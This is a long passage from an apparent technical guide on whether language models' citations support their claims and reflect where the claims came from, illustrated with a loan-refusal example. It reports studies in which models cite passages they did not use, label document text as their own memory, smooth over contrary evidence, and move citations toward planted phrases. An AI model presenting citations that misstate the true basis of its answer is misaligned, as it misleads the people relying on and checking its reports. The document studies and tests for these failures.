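Citing while writing reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. A language model writes from left to right, and the citation usually comes after the claim, so the model still chooses a source for a claim it has already written, though one sentence later instead of a whole draft later. A system can reverse the order by making the model copy the relevant passage before it writes the claim, but the model might still answer from memory.

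### Correcting citations with CiteFix

Maheshwari, Tenneti and Nakkiran (2025) based *CiteFix* on errors in a retrieval product they were developing at Amazon. For one model, about 80% of the facts that readers could not verify from the cited source appeared in another retrieved document, so the model had cited the wrong passage more often than it had made something up.

CiteFix splits the finished answer at its citations, scores every retrieved document against each piece, and replaces the citations with the best-scoring documents. The simplest score counts shared words. A better one weights that count at 0.8 and the document's match to the user's question at 0.2. A third compares meanings using a neural network trained on examples from the same field.

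The second and third versions raised the share of answers that passed an overall quality test by 15.5% and 15.8%, relative to the uncorrected model. The word-based version took 0.015 seconds per claim and the neural one took 0.389. Asking a language model to pick the source took 1.586 seconds and raised the share by only 1.9%. With only 50 test questions, a 15.8% gain means at most six or seven more passes. Correction can also lower scores. One model that already cited well scored 21% above the baseline, but only 10.5% above it after the word-based correction.

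Maheshwari and colleagues describe the correct reference as the one the model generated the fact from, but they checked only whether the reference contained the fact. CiteFix therefore makes citations support their claims better, but it may misstate where a claim came from. It also keeps the original number of citations, so an invented claim that had one citation will still have one, pointing to the passage most similar to it. A lender using this method would need to set a minimum similarity score and remove citations that fall below it.

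### Training a model to cite with SelfCite

Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, chose citations by their effect on the model. If a statement depends on the cited sentences, removing them should make the model less likely to write it. If those sentences are enough, the model should remain likely to write it with everything else removed. For a statement *r*, cited sentences *E* and the full set of source sentences *C*, the two scores are:

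necessity = log p(r | C) − log p(r | C without E)

sufficiency = log p(r | E) − log p(r | C)

Adding them cancels the middle term and gives the reward:

reward = log p(r | E) − log p(r | C without E)

The loan case can illustrate the reward with invented probabilities. Given only the right lines of the bank statements, the assistant writes "payments are €1,840" with probability 0.54. Without those lines, the probability falls to 0.001 because the assistant has no other source for the figure. The reward is log(0.54/0.001), or about 6.3. For "the cap is 43%", the probability is also 0.54 given only clause 4.2, but it falls only to 0.30 without the clause because the assistant learned the American limit in training. The reward is about 0.6.

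Chuang and colleagues had a model propose ten citations for each statement and kept the one with the highest reward. In one example, a sentence summarizing a government report drew on source sentences 302, 303 and 306. The model first cited 303, 305 and 306, but the candidate with the highest reward had the right three. They then trained the model on 2,000 documents with questions, teaching it to prefer the selected citations to its original ones. The selected citations tended to be longer, and the model at first learned to cite more text without citing more accurately. To counter this, the researchers padded some of the original citations with random nearby sentences.

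Training raised the citation quality score on LongBench-Cite from 73.8 to 77.9, and the score reached 79.1 when the trained model also chose among ten candidates. The proportion of correct answers hardly changed.

The reward measures influence, but GPT-4o, which graded the results, judged only whether the cited text supported the statement. Chuang and colleagues therefore showed that rewarding influence improves support, without directly measuring how much it improves source faithfulness. The method also compares citations for the same statement, so Clause 4.2 may well be the best available citation for the cap even at a reward of 0.6. The trained assistant would then cite it, and the reader would not learn that the cap came largely from the assistant's memory.

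### Marking what the model already knew

Shen and colleagues let the model cite its own parametric memory. In their format, RAEL, the model reviews the retrieved documents and its own knowledge, then lists its references before answering. Each reference is either an extract from a document or a statement from memory with a confidence score. For example, if a user asks for the capital of the country where the Treaty on European Union was signed, the model can cite a document for the fact that the treaty was signed in the Netherlands, and cite its own memory, with a confidence of 0.8, for the fact that Amsterdam is the capital.

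Their training method, INTRALIGN, teaches a model to use this format. To set the confidence scores, the researchers have the model write several passages from memory, then count how many contain the right answer. GPT-4o writes sample responses, and the researchers discard those with wrong answers or unsupported citations. During training, they give extra weight to the references, confidence scores and citation markers, which make up only a small part of the text.

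The method helped most when the documents lacked the answer but the model knew it. In those cases, the 70-billion-parameter Llama model was 57% accurate when prompted to use the method's format and 76% accurate when trained to use it. Training also raised the share of its statements supported by their references from 52% to 76%. Its stated confidence differed from its accuracy by about 9 percentage points on average.

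The labels can still be false. Some models rewrote a retrieved document and labeled the result as their own knowledge, particularly when the document looked unconvincing. On questions that the model could not answer from memory, this happened with about 5% of the smaller trained model's memory references and 10% of the larger one's. The measurement does not cover the reverse error, which is more worrying in the loan case because the assistant would produce the cap from memory but cite the policy as its source.

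The policy is the only authority on the lender's cap, so a statement such as "The cap is 43% (from memory, confidence 0.9)" should stop the recommendation, even if that label is accurate.

### What commercial interfaces return

Several companies offer citations through their model APIs. Anthropic's *Citations*, part of the documentation for its Claude models, describes a system that splits documents into sentences and returns the answer in pieces, each with any supporting citations. A citation contains the quoted text, the document's number and the quote's position, given as a range of characters in plain text or pages in a PDF. Developers can also supply their own blocks of text, which the system does not split further.

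Software copies the quoted text from the document, so the model cannot misquote it. In a version of the page whose code examples use Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic described the citations as "guaranteed to contain valid pointers to the provided documents". The version whose examples use Claude Opus 5.5 describes the same mechanism but omits that wording. A valid pointer means that the quoted text exists in the source. The text may still not support the claim, and the model may not have used it.

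The interface also doesn't guarantee that every claim has a citation. When a developer asks for a list of fields, such as income and monthly payments, Anthropic advises checking that each field has a value and at least one citation, since either can be missing. Prompts that ask only for structured data may produce few citations or none. The system cannot cite a scanned PDF without extractable text, and an applicant's bank statements could easily be scans.

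OpenAI's file search gives less detail. An example response identifies the cited file and a position in the answer, but not the passage in the file. According to OpenAI's *File search*, the response omits the retrieved passages unless the developer requests them. A lender that kept the default would know that the assistant cited the policy, but not which clause the assistant had received. For web searches, OpenAI returns the page's address and title and the part of the answer that the page relates to.

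Cohere, a company that sells language models to businesses, lets developers choose when citations arrive. Cohere's *RAG Citations* explains that in "accurate" mode, they arrive after the entire response. Developers who care more about speed can use "fast" mode.

Google sells a separate service that adds citations to finished text, whether a person or a model wrote it. According to Google's *Check grounding with RAG*, the service treats each sentence as one claim and gives it a citation only if the sources support all of it. In one example, a sentence stating that *Titanic* starred Brad Pitt and Kate Winslet gets no citation, even though Winslet was in the film. In another, the sentence "It was released in 1997" gets a citation to a passage about the ship's sinking in 1912, which does not mention the film's release, while the other passage supplied gives the exact date. This may be an error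 in the documentation, but a citation like that would pass any test that only checks whether it points to a real passage.

### Citing records, rules and calculations

Most research on citations concerns questions that a document can answer. A recommendation also depends on rules, arithmetic and facts about a particular person, and a reader needs to be able to check each one.

A citation to a personal record needs the entry's identifier and the date of the data, since a bank balance changes daily. The identifier should not contain the applicant's name, because the identifier will appear in logs and error messages. A citation to a rule needs the clause number and version. With Anthropic's custom blocks, the lender could make each clause and bank entry a separate block that the assistant can cite.

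A language model can do simple division, but a figure it calculates in its own text has no separate record behind it. The lender can have ordinary software do the arithmetic and return the inputs, formula and result under an identifier for the explanation to cite. Cohere handles tool output this way. In its weather example, the citation for "28°C" points to the result of a particular weather tool call.

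Claims that something is missing also need a source. For example, there is no passage to quote for the claim "The applicant has no approved exception", so the assistant should cite the result of a search of the exceptions register, with the time of the search.

### The loan explanation in full

With these identifiers in place, the officer could receive the following text:

> **I recommend refusing this application.** The applicant is asking for a personal loan to buy furniture (source 3, "product" and "purpose"). For personal loans, monthly debt payments may not exceed 43% of monthly income (source 1, clause 4.2). Loans that pay off existing debts are exempt (source 1, clause 4.5), but this loan is for a different purpose (source 3, "purpose"). The applicant earns €4,000 a month (source 2, line 3). Monthly debt payments are €1,150 for a mortgage, €420 for a car loan and €270 for a credit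 card (source 2, lines 8, 11 and 15). They total €1,840, or 46% of income, which exceeds the 43% cap (source 4).

| Source | Record | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lending policy, version 12, clauses 4.2 and 4.5 | The cap, the loans it covers and the exemption |
| 2 | Bank statements for February 2026, lines 3, 8, 11 and 15 | Salary and three debt payments |
| 3 | Application form, "product" and "purpose" fields | Personal loan; furniture |
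| 4 | Calculation run on 3 March 2026 | 1,150 + 420 + 270 = 1,840; 1,840 ÷ 4,000 = 0.46; 0.46 > 0.43 |

This version states that the cap applies to this kind of loan, which the shorter explanation only implied. It also lists the debts separately, so an applicant who paid off the car last month can see the mistake at once. It leaves out the €120 reduction, which the lender has not yet tested on the assistant.

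Even if all the citations are correct, the postcode could still have determined the outcome, unless the lender's software computes the recommendation from the cited figures and rules.

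## Check that each cited source supports the claim

Before the loan officer sees an explanation, the lender can check every citation in four steps. The source must exist, any quoted words must appear in it, the passage must support the claim, and the source must be reliable and current. This order saves work because software can easily do the first two checks, and a citation that fails either one needs no further reading. None of the four checks can detect post-rationalization, because they cover only the finished text and its sources.

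### Checking that the source and the quotation exist

The lender first checks each citation against the list of identifiers in the assistant's input. An assistant that cites scientific papers from memory has no such list, and it may combine a plausible title, real researchers and a real journal into a citation for a paper that does not exist.

*Source or It Didn't Happen* (2026) reports that the organizers of ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, rejected at least 647 submissions over fabricated references. *MuninAI* (2026) mentions an audit that estimated about 146,000 fabricated citations in the research literature of 2025. But such counts depend heavily on the method. The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) gave a fabrication rate of 17% for surveys of language-model research, but that figure came from errors in extracting and classifying the references.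 A second reading, which took the reference lists of 50 surveys from their source files, found a rate of about 0.14%.

In *CiteAudit*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested automatic checkers on 6,475 real references and 2,967 fake ones. They made 2,500 of the fakes by altering the title, authors or other details of real references, and collected the other 467 from actual manuscripts. GPT-5.2 caught 91% of the altered references and flagged none of the 3,586 real ones mixed in with them. On the manuscript references, it caught 78% of the fakes but also flagged 48% of the real ones. Shi and colleagues consider the results on the two sets consistent, which is hard to reconcile with the rise in false alarms from zero to 48%. Their own system, which looks references up on the web and in scholarly databases, caught 95% of the manuscript fakes and flagged 5% of the real references. A quarter of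 its flags were still wrong, because real references far outnumbered fake ones.

Flagged references should therefore get a second look, because deleting them automatically would remove many good ones. *Source or It Didn't Happen* uses a third verdict for references that a checker cannot settle, such as non-academic sources missing from scholarly indexes.

*CiteGuard* (Choi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) addresses the related question of whether a model's citation matches the one a human author would have chosen for the same text. The system searches for papers before it judges, and it scored 68.1% on the CiteME benchmark, where people scored 69.2%. A citation that doesn't match may still be correct, because another paper may support the sentence just as well, and CiteGuard also looks for such alternatives.

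The second check compares the quotation with the source, character by character. In a test of medical answers, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (*Verifiable by Construction*, 2026) also accepted quotations with small formatting differences or an ellipsis in the middle. A lender should be warier of the ellipsis, because it can reverse a quotation's meaning. For example, "Monthly debt payments may … exceed 43% of monthly income" uses only words from clause 4.2 of the lender's policy, but the clause forbids payments above that limit.

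### Citation recall and citation precision

The third check, support, has two standard measures. Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, defined them for the ALCE benchmark, which scores cited answers automatically. Let *s* be a claim, *C* the passages it cites, and φ a test that gives 1 if the passages entail the claim and 0 if they don't. *Citation recall* for the claim is:

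recall(s) = 1 if C is not empty and φ(C, s) = 1; otherwise 0

The test joins all the cited passages, so two of them may each supply half the evidence for a claim. An explanation's recall is the average score of its claims.

*Citation precision* measures whether the citations are needed. A citation *c* is irrelevant if it fails to support the claim alone and the other citations manage without it:

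c is irrelevant if φ(c, s) = 0 and φ(C without c, s) = 1

A citation scores 1 if its claim has a recall of 1 and the citation is not irrelevant. Every citation on an unsupported claim therefore scores 0. The precision of an explanation is the average score of its citations.

Suppose the lender's assistant produces an explanation with four claims and five citations:

| Claim | Citations | Recall | Citations that score 1 |
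|---|---|---|---|
| The applicant earns €4,000 a month | Bank statements, line 3 | 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Monthly debt payments are €1,840 | Calculation record; application form, "purpose" field | 1 | 1 of 2 |
| The cap for personal loans is 43% | Policy, clause 4.2 | 1 | 1 of 1 |
| The applicant missed a card payment in January | Bank statements for February | 0 | 0 of 1 |

Three of the four claims have support, so recall is 75%. The application form is irrelevant because it doesn't contain the €1,840 and the calculation record does. The February statements score 0 because they don't cover January. The other three of the five citations are good, so precision is 60%.

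Precision and recall have to be read together. If the assistant deleted the citation to the February statements but kept the claim about the missed payment, precision would rise to 75% and recall would not change. ALCE does not penalize a claim for having two citations that are each sufficient to support it, because readers may want several sources for an important statement.

Gao and colleagues found that a system could get almost perfect citation scores by returning the top search result as its answer and citing it, which is why ALCE also scores fluency and correctness. Average scores are also a problem for the lender because they treat all claims alike. A recall of 75% may be tolerable if the unsupported claim is a background remark, but a claim about a missed payment could decide the case. If a claim that important is unsupported, the lender should hold back the recommendation whatever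 the average, as it should with unsourced claims.

### Entailment models, language-model judges and people

ALCE's φ is TRUE, an *entailment model*, which predicts whether one text follows from another. TRUE has 11 billion parameters, and its developers trained it on pairs of texts with known answers. Its results matched human judgments 85.1% of the time for recall and 77.6% for precision. It outputs only yes or no, so it handles partial support poorly. If one citation establishes half of a claim and another establishes all of it, ALCE marks the first as irrelevant, though a person might consider it helpful.

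A language model can also act as the judge. It can return graded verdicts and point out the missing part, but its verdicts depend on its instructions. *LLMpedia* (2026) describes a common mistake, in which the judge treats a source that does not mention a claim as contradicting it. The paper fixed this by adding a separate verdict for insufficient evidence, with a strict rule and worked examples. In the loan case, the February statements neither support nor refute a missed payment in January, so the officer should ask for the January statements. A contradiction would instead mean that the assistant had misread the file.

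*Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025) compared GPT-4o with human judges on whether cited sources supported the claims in answers from 45 entries in a research competition, covering 36 topics. Their verdicts matched exactly in 56% of cases when the people worked from scratch and in 72% when they edited GPT-4o's verdicts. The higher figure may partly reflect people accepting the verdicts they were shown. Most disagreements concerned partial support. When a second person and a different model reviewed the disputed cases, both agreed with GPT-4o more often than with the first person. Some of the human errors came from careless reading.

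Human review is therefore an unreliable benchmark when the reviewer is tired or has a thousand files to check. But automatic judges are also unreliable on claims that depend on several documents. *Citation Failure in LLMs* (Buchmann and Gurevych, 2025) cites earlier work in which the accuracy of such judges fell to about 50% in complex cases. A claim like "46% of income" depends on several documents because checking it requires both the salary and the debts. Ordinary software already calculates that figure for the lender, so its reviewers can focus on verdicts of partial support and claims about which rule applies.

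### Right answers with incomplete evidence

An unsupported claim may be wrong, or it may be right but lack a needed citation. Buchmann and Gurevych call the first *response failure* and the second *citation failure*. In their example, a user asks when a coup took place in the capital of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. One document identifies Kinshasa as the capital, and another reports a coup there on 28 March 2004. The answer "1960" is a response failure because neither document supports it. If the answer is "28 March 2004" but cites only the second document, it is a citation failure because the reader cannot confirm that Kinshasa is the capital.

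Buchmann and Gurevych tested 18 models on questions with known answers and known evidence, and scored the citations only where the answer was right. When one document held the answer, nearly all models with at least 3 billion parameters cited it more than 95% of the time. Models did worse on MuSiQue, whose questions require chains of two to four facts. GPT-5.2, the best model tested, answered 69% of these correctly, and for those it cited 87% of the documents needed. Qwen3-32B, a smaller open model, cited 76%. Models usually cited the document that contained the answer and left out documents from earlier in the chain. Combining a model's own citations with search scores and some of its internal signals improved the results for every model the researchers tried this on.

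The two failures need different fixes. If the assistant correctly gives the ratio as 46% but cites only the debts, software can add the salary line and the officer can carry on. If it wrongly gives the ratio as 64%, better citations won't help, and the recommendation has to go back. If a checker reports both cases as "unsupported", the lender can't tell which fix is needed.

### How often support fails

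In early 2023, Liu, Zhang and Liang put 1,450 queries to each of four search engines that wrote cited answers: Bing Chat, NeevaAI, perplexity.ai and YouChat (*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, 2023). Human judges found that citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences, and that 74.5% of the citations supported their sentence. People still quote these figures, but they describe products from more than three years ago.

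Later audits count different things, so their results don't form a clear trend with the earlier ones. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey, reports that one 2026 audit found insufficient support for about 11% of 98,020 claims. For *Verified Misguidance* (2026), Seo, Jeong and colleagues asked ten models from five companies 11,200 questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, in March and April 2026. They then used GPT-4o mini to check 761,495 citations against the text of the cited pages. In 30.6% of cases, the page contained no evidence for the claim or only tangential evidence. Part of the gap may arise because the first audit counted claims and the second counted citations, since a claim with three citations can have support even if two of them fail.

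Seo and colleagues describe the 30.6% as citations that distort their sources, but they count only scores of 1 and 2 on their five-point scale as failures. A sentence that reverses what the page states scores 3, so the rate leaves out some of the worst errors.

The rates per model ranged from 12.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 44.9%, with GPT-5 at 42.3%. Some of that spread may come from the method. Anthropic and Google return the exact text that each citation covers. OpenAI, xAI and Perplexity only put markers in the answer, so Seo and colleagues took two sentences around each marker. The extra text may include claims that the citation wasn't meant to support, which would make those three companies look worse. The judge agreed well with people on a sample of 200 citations, but this doesn't show whether the excerpts were fair.

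The more citations an answer contains, the more likely it is that at least one fails, even when the failure rate is low. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed on 13.1% of its citations, but it averaged 12.7 per response, and 62.9% of its responses contained at least one failure. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) found no significant relation between how often six models cited sources and how accurate they were. GPT-5 cited sources in 97.8% of responses and was right 85.0% of the time, while Gemini 3 Pro cited them in 84.7% and was right 93.7% of the time.

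Zhang and colleagues asked 14 models 222 questions about heart disease and diabetes. They gave each model the same sections of four clinical guidelines and told it to attach an exact quotation to every claim. They then gave a judge model only the question, the claim and the quotations. The table shows the results of each check for six models, as a share of all the claims each model made.

| Model | Has a citation (%) | Has an exact quotation (%) | Quotation fully supports it (%) | After a search for better quotations (%) |
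|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 100.0 | 99.1 | 78.3 | 92.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.8 | 98.3 | 75.6 | 92.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0 | 100.0 | 73.5 | 92.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0 | 98.0 | 37.1 | 85.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 98.5 | 97.9 | 33.1 | 88.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8 | 56.5 | 24.9 | 38.6 |

Claude Opus 5 copied its quotations perfectly, but the quotations fully supported little more than a third of its claims. The rest were not necessarily false. Nearly all of them had partial support, and when Zhang and colleagues searched the guideline sections again, they found full support for 85.1%. Most of the shortfall therefore came from the model failing to cite evidence that was in the guideline. A clinician would still have to open the guideline to find the missing evidence. This test is stricter than one that lets the judge read the whole document. A model wrote the questions, so the rates may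 differ for real ones.

*OpenBioRQ* (2026) tested models on unsolved biomedical questions for which they had to find the literature themselves. Three models gave 4,649 citations to real sources, of which 37.4% supported the claim, 46.7% supported part of it and 15.9% pointed to the wrong paper. With a second judge model, the last figure was 10.6%. The first judge, a GLM model, rated the two rival models' citations lower than the second judge did and GLM's own citations higher, though GLM gave only 97. An organization that uses the same model to write and judge citations should at least try another judge on a sample.

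Legal work also needs a test of whether the cited source applies to the situation. *When Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026), an evaluation of lease interpretation, assesses whether the evidence is traceable, applies to the situation and supports each claim. It separately assesses whether the system should have answered, asked for clarification, abstained or referred the person elsewhere. Applicability is easy to miss in the loan case too. If the loan were exempt under clause 4.5, clause 4.2 would still support "the cap is 43%", and an entailment model should pass the citation. A checker can catch the error only if the explanation also states that the cap applies to this loan.

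### Checking that the source is reliable and current

A source can support a claim and still be unsuitable. Seo and colleagues scored how well each type of source suits each subject. Forums, for example, got the highest score for programming and the lowest for medicine. By this standard, 27.1% of citations came from unsuitable sources. The rate was 38.3% in medicine, law and finance, compared with 21.1% in other subjects.

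Models that did well on support often did badly on source suitability. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest rate of unsupported citations, but 30.1% of its citations were to unsuitable sources, compared with 8.0% for GPT-5. Models from the same company had similar results, so Seo and colleagues suspect that the company's search system matters more than the model. Depending on the model, 71.3% to 96.1% of responses contained at least one citation that failed on support, source type or purpose (such as an advertisement cited for a factual question).

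Some of the cited pages come from other language models. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. They could extract text from 19,154 of the cited sources, and Pangram, an AI-text detector, labelled about 16% of these as AI-generated. The share was 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT.

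The true share is probably higher, because Pangram missed 31% of 105 articles from websites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-generated text, while it wrongly flagged none of 200 texts written by people. An AI-generated page may be accurate, but it may also repeat a model's error, and an assistant that cites it will then appear to have independent confirmation.

Pages also disappear. In the audit by Seo and colleagues, between 2.1% and 15.5% of each model's citations led to dead pages. One model cited an excellent source, the US National Climate Assessment, at a government web address that had closed months earlier.

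A lender that restricts its assistant to internal documents avoids most of these problems, but it still has to check dates and reliability. Software can confirm that version 12 of the policy was in force on 3 March and that the bank statements are recent enough. Judging reliability takes more thought. A statement directly from the bank deserves more trust than a PDF the applicant uploaded, so the record for each source should include its origin.

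### Contrary evidence left out

All four checks examine what the assistant wrote, so they can miss what it left out. Suppose line 11 of the bank statements describes the €420 car payment as the final instalment. The explanation cites the right lines and correctly gives February's payments as €1,840, or 46% of income. But from March the payments will be €1,420, or 35.5% of income, which is well under the cap. The refusal is therefore a mistake, even though citation recall and precision are both 100%.

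*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022) warned that exact quotations can still be cherry-picked, and suggested using a second, adversarial model to look for evidence against the claim.

Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, built a measure on a similar idea. They call a claim *smoothed* if some evidence supports it but it is stronger or broader than the evidence as a whole allows. For each main conclusion in a report, one model searches the cited documents for support and another searches them for anything that limits or contradicts the conclusion. A third groups the findings by topic, and a judge scores the claim from 1 (no smoothing) to 5. In one example, a report concluded that one image-generation method was more promising than another. A cited paper reported that this method won in human ratings,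 but the paper's results table also showed that it lost on a standard benchmark.

They tested seven systems on four sets of research questions and treated scores of 3 or more as materially misleading. GPT-5.6 Sol did best, with 25% to 27% of its claims at that level, depending on the question set. Claude Opus 5.5 had 45% to 54%, and Gemini Deep Research had 85% to 93%. Long research reports give a model more room to overstate than a loan explanation does, and the scores depend on a model's judgment of what counts as too strong. Even so, the best system overstated about a quarter of its conclusions while citing documents it could have used to correct them.

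Models also tend to turn disagreement into agreement. *Citing Less Critically* (2026) had six models write citation sentences for scientific papers and compared them with the sentences the human authors had written in the same places. The models drew a contrast with the cited work in only 34.6% to 50.6% of the cases where the human sentence did, depending on the model. They matched the human sentence 60% to 80% of the time when it merely mentioned the work.

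Judges also need to be tested on whether they notice omissions. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) tests this by deleting central findings from a research agent's notes. In one example, the edited notes on a mouse study read plausibly and still mention a gap in the evidence, but they leave out the strongest results, so a judge who sees only those notes has no reason to object.

The search for contrary evidence therefore has to cover more than the cited passages. Singha Roy and colleagues search whole documents, but only those that the report cites, so they could miss contrary evidence in a document that the assistant left out. A loan file is small enough to search in full. The lender could give a second model the recommendation, the whole file and the whole policy, and ask it for the best reasons to approve the loan. In this case it should return line 11, and the officer could then ask the applicant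 whether the car is paid off.

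## Test whether the model used the sources it cites

The assistant cites clause 4.2 of the lender's policy for the 43% cap, and the clause contains that number. To find out whether the assistant took the number from the clause, the lender has to change the input and rerun the assistant. Researchers have done this in two main ways. In a planting test, they copy words from the answer into a passage the model did not cite and check whether the citation moves to that passage. In a substitution test, they change a fact in the passages and check whether the answer changes to match.

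### The planting test

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the paper that defined source faithfulness, derives two requirements from that definition. If someone alters the relevant information in a cited document, the model should change its statement or arrive at it some other way. If someone adds an irrelevant document, the citations should stay the same as long as the answer does. Wallat and colleagues tested only the second requirement because they thought testing the first required a better understanding of the model's internals.

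Their planting test has four steps:

1. The model answers a question from five retrieved passages and cites them.
2. The researchers copy a short cited phrase from the answer, typically about four tokens long, to the end of a passage that the model did not cite for it.
3. The model answers the question again with the altered passage in its input.
4. If the phrase reappears in the new answer, the researchers check whether the model now cites the altered passage for it.

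For a question asking who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*, the researchers added the answer, "Carl Weathers", to a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address. The model then cited that passage as well as the two it had cited before.

The model was Command R+, a Cohere model with 104 billion parameters, trained specifically to give cited answers. The questions came from NaturalQuestions, a collection of real user questions that Wikipedia can answer. The results depended heavily on which passage the words were added to.

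| Altered passage | Phrases planted | Phrase reappeared | Altered passage cited | Rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved for an unrelated question | 1,344 | 936 | 116 | 12 |
| Judged relevant by the model but not cited | 702 | 476 | 273 | 57 |
| Cited for a different statement | 829 | 525 | 290 | 55 |

The highest figure, 57%, is a share of the planted phrases that reappeared, not of the citations a user would ordinarily see, though the paper's abstract describes it as "up to 57%" of citations lacking faithfulness. As a share of all 702 planted phrases, it would be 39%. Command R+ also cited about three of the five passages for an average statement, so it could add the altered passage without dropping a genuine source.

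Wallat and colleagues also checked whether the altered passages had become usable evidence. They took the 273 cases behind the 57% and gave the model only the altered passage. It produced the phrase again in 57 cases, compared with 111 when it had only the passages it originally cited. The researchers had expected almost none from the altered passages and many more from the original ones. The difference supports their reading of the test, but the low figure for the original passages means that the model's answers were unstable, so any comparison between two runs is less certain.

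### Adding a control

If a model cites an altered passage, it might have cited that passage anyway. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with a control in which they planted nothing, and subtracted one rate from the other:

attributable rate = share citing the passage with the plant − share citing it without the plant

Khan and Bhuyan used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and required exactly one citation per sentence, so the model had to drop its original source to cite the altered one. In one case, it correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, even though the article about Ledger was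 still in the input.

The main measure used retrieved passages that the answer had not cited. Removing the planted text restores the original input, and the model was set to give the same output for the same input, so it again leaves the passage uncited. The control rate is therefore zero by design, and the whole measured rate is due to the planted text.

| Dataset | Claims tested | Citation moved to the plant | Rate (%) |
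|---|---|---|---|
| NaturalQuestions | 371 | 52 | 14.0 |
| QAMPARI | 319 | 29 | 9.1 |
| HAGRID | 433 | 64 | 14.8 |
| RAGTruth | 864 | 25 | 2.9 |

The first three datasets draw on Wikipedia. RAGTruth uses other web text and has longer answers, and the study could not determine which of these differences lowered the rate.

The control, which had no planted words, mattered most for passages that the model had already cited for a different sentence. Khan and Bhuyan selected passages that the answer already cited, so the model cited them in 100% of control cases. With the planted words, it cited them somewhere in the new answer in 79% to 90% of cases. This high rate is not evidence of post-rationalization, because planting the words lowered it. When Khan and Bhuyan counted only citations attached to the claim they had copied the words from, the rate attributable to the planted words was 11% to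 20%. Wallat and colleagues also counted only citations for the copied phrase, so citations elsewhere in the answer probably do not explain their 55%.

The control also would not have reduced the 57% by much if Command R+ gave repeatable answers. A more likely reason for the gap between 57% and 14% is that Command R+ could cite several passages at once, though the two studies also used different models and different rules for choosing the words.

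Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that a moved citation may be legitimate. After the planting, the cartoon passage contains the words of the answer, so a model told to answer only from the passages could reasonably cite it. They did not check by hand how often this explanation fits. It is not very plausible for a fragment like "Heath Ledger plays the", which does not name the role.

### Rewarding correct answers did not help

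Some companies and researchers now use reinforcement learning to train models to search for information, rewarding the model whenever its final answer matches a known correct one. Khan and Bhuyan tested three such models, Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, all trained from the same Qwen model, to see whether better answers came with more faithful citations.

Search-R1 and ReSearch did not differ significantly from the original model in how often they followed the planted information. The differences ranged from −1.6 to +4.3 percentage points across the datasets. R-Search followed it more often on all four datasets, and its 3-point increase on RAGTruth was statistically significant. The study could reliably detect only changes of about 7 points or more, so it could have missed a small improvement. It also gave every model a fixed set of passages, although these three had learned to run their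 own searches. Search-R1 declined to answer up to 52% of the questions in a dataset, perhaps because it would normally have searched again.

The result is unsurprising, because the reward doesn't depend on citations. A model that finds the right answer but cites the wrong passage still gets the full reward. Khan and Bhuyan suggest planting words during training and penalizing the model whenever its citation follows them. SelfCite was an earlier attempt to include citations in the reward, based on how much the cited text influenced the model.

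### How one small model decides to cite

To find out why a few copied words would attract a citation, van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion parameters. They asked it simple questions, such as what the capital of Uganda is, once with a document containing the answer and once with an irrelevant one. They then used *activation patching*, which copies the numbers that one part of the network computes in one run into the same part in the other run. If this makes the model start or stop citing, that part helps to control citations.

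To measure this, they compared the model's preference for an opening bracket, which begins a citation, with its preference for a full stop, which ends the sentence. Let *D* be the difference between the two preferences. The score for a patch is:

score = (D patched − D irrelevant) / (D relevant − D irrelevant)

A score of 0 means that the patch changed nothing, and a score of 1 means that it fully restored the preference for citing.

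The process appeared to start with matching names. Early layers marked "Uganda" in the question as a word that had already appeared in the document. Middle layers combined this signal with others, and late layers raised the probability of the bracket. Disrupting one component in the middle layers removed more than 60% of the citing behavior, but no single component could produce a citation on its own.

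The network's activity at the answer word was not among the strongest influences on the citation, as it should have been if the model cited a document because it had taken the answer from it. Van Dort and Heuss suggest that the model chooses citations by a process that runs alongside answering and is partly separate from it. When they strengthened the citing components by 20%, they recovered over 90% of missing citations, with almost no effect on the answers.

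The researchers did not trace how the model produces its answers, so the separation is still a hypothesis. They also studied only one model, mostly with one document at a time. But matching names would explain the planting results well. In the loan case, matching names would be a poor guide, because "personal loan" and "monthly debt payments" appear in both the applicant's file and clause 4.2. That overlap could be enough to trigger a citation regardless of where the 43% came from.

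### The substitution test

The planting test shows that a citation can change while the answer stays the same, but it cannot show where the answer came from. To find that out, Abbas and colleagues changed the information itself, using the requirement that Wallat and colleagues had left untested.

The researchers found a value, usually a date, that appeared in both the model's answer and the retrieved passages. They replaced it everywhere in the passages with a false value and asked the question again. If the model gave the false value, they counted the claim as coming from the passages. If it repeated the original value, which was no longer in the input, they counted the claim as coming from memory. They set aside answers that gave neither value and excluded questions that contained the original value.

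In one example, every passage dated *Smokey and the Bandit* to 1952. The model still wrote 1977, the correct year, and cited three of the passages for it. In another, the passages dated the first iPhone to 1967, and the model repeated that date. The iPhone answer is wrong, but its citations correctly show where the date came from.

The main test used 800 factual questions for each model.

| Model | Claims from memory | Rate (%) |
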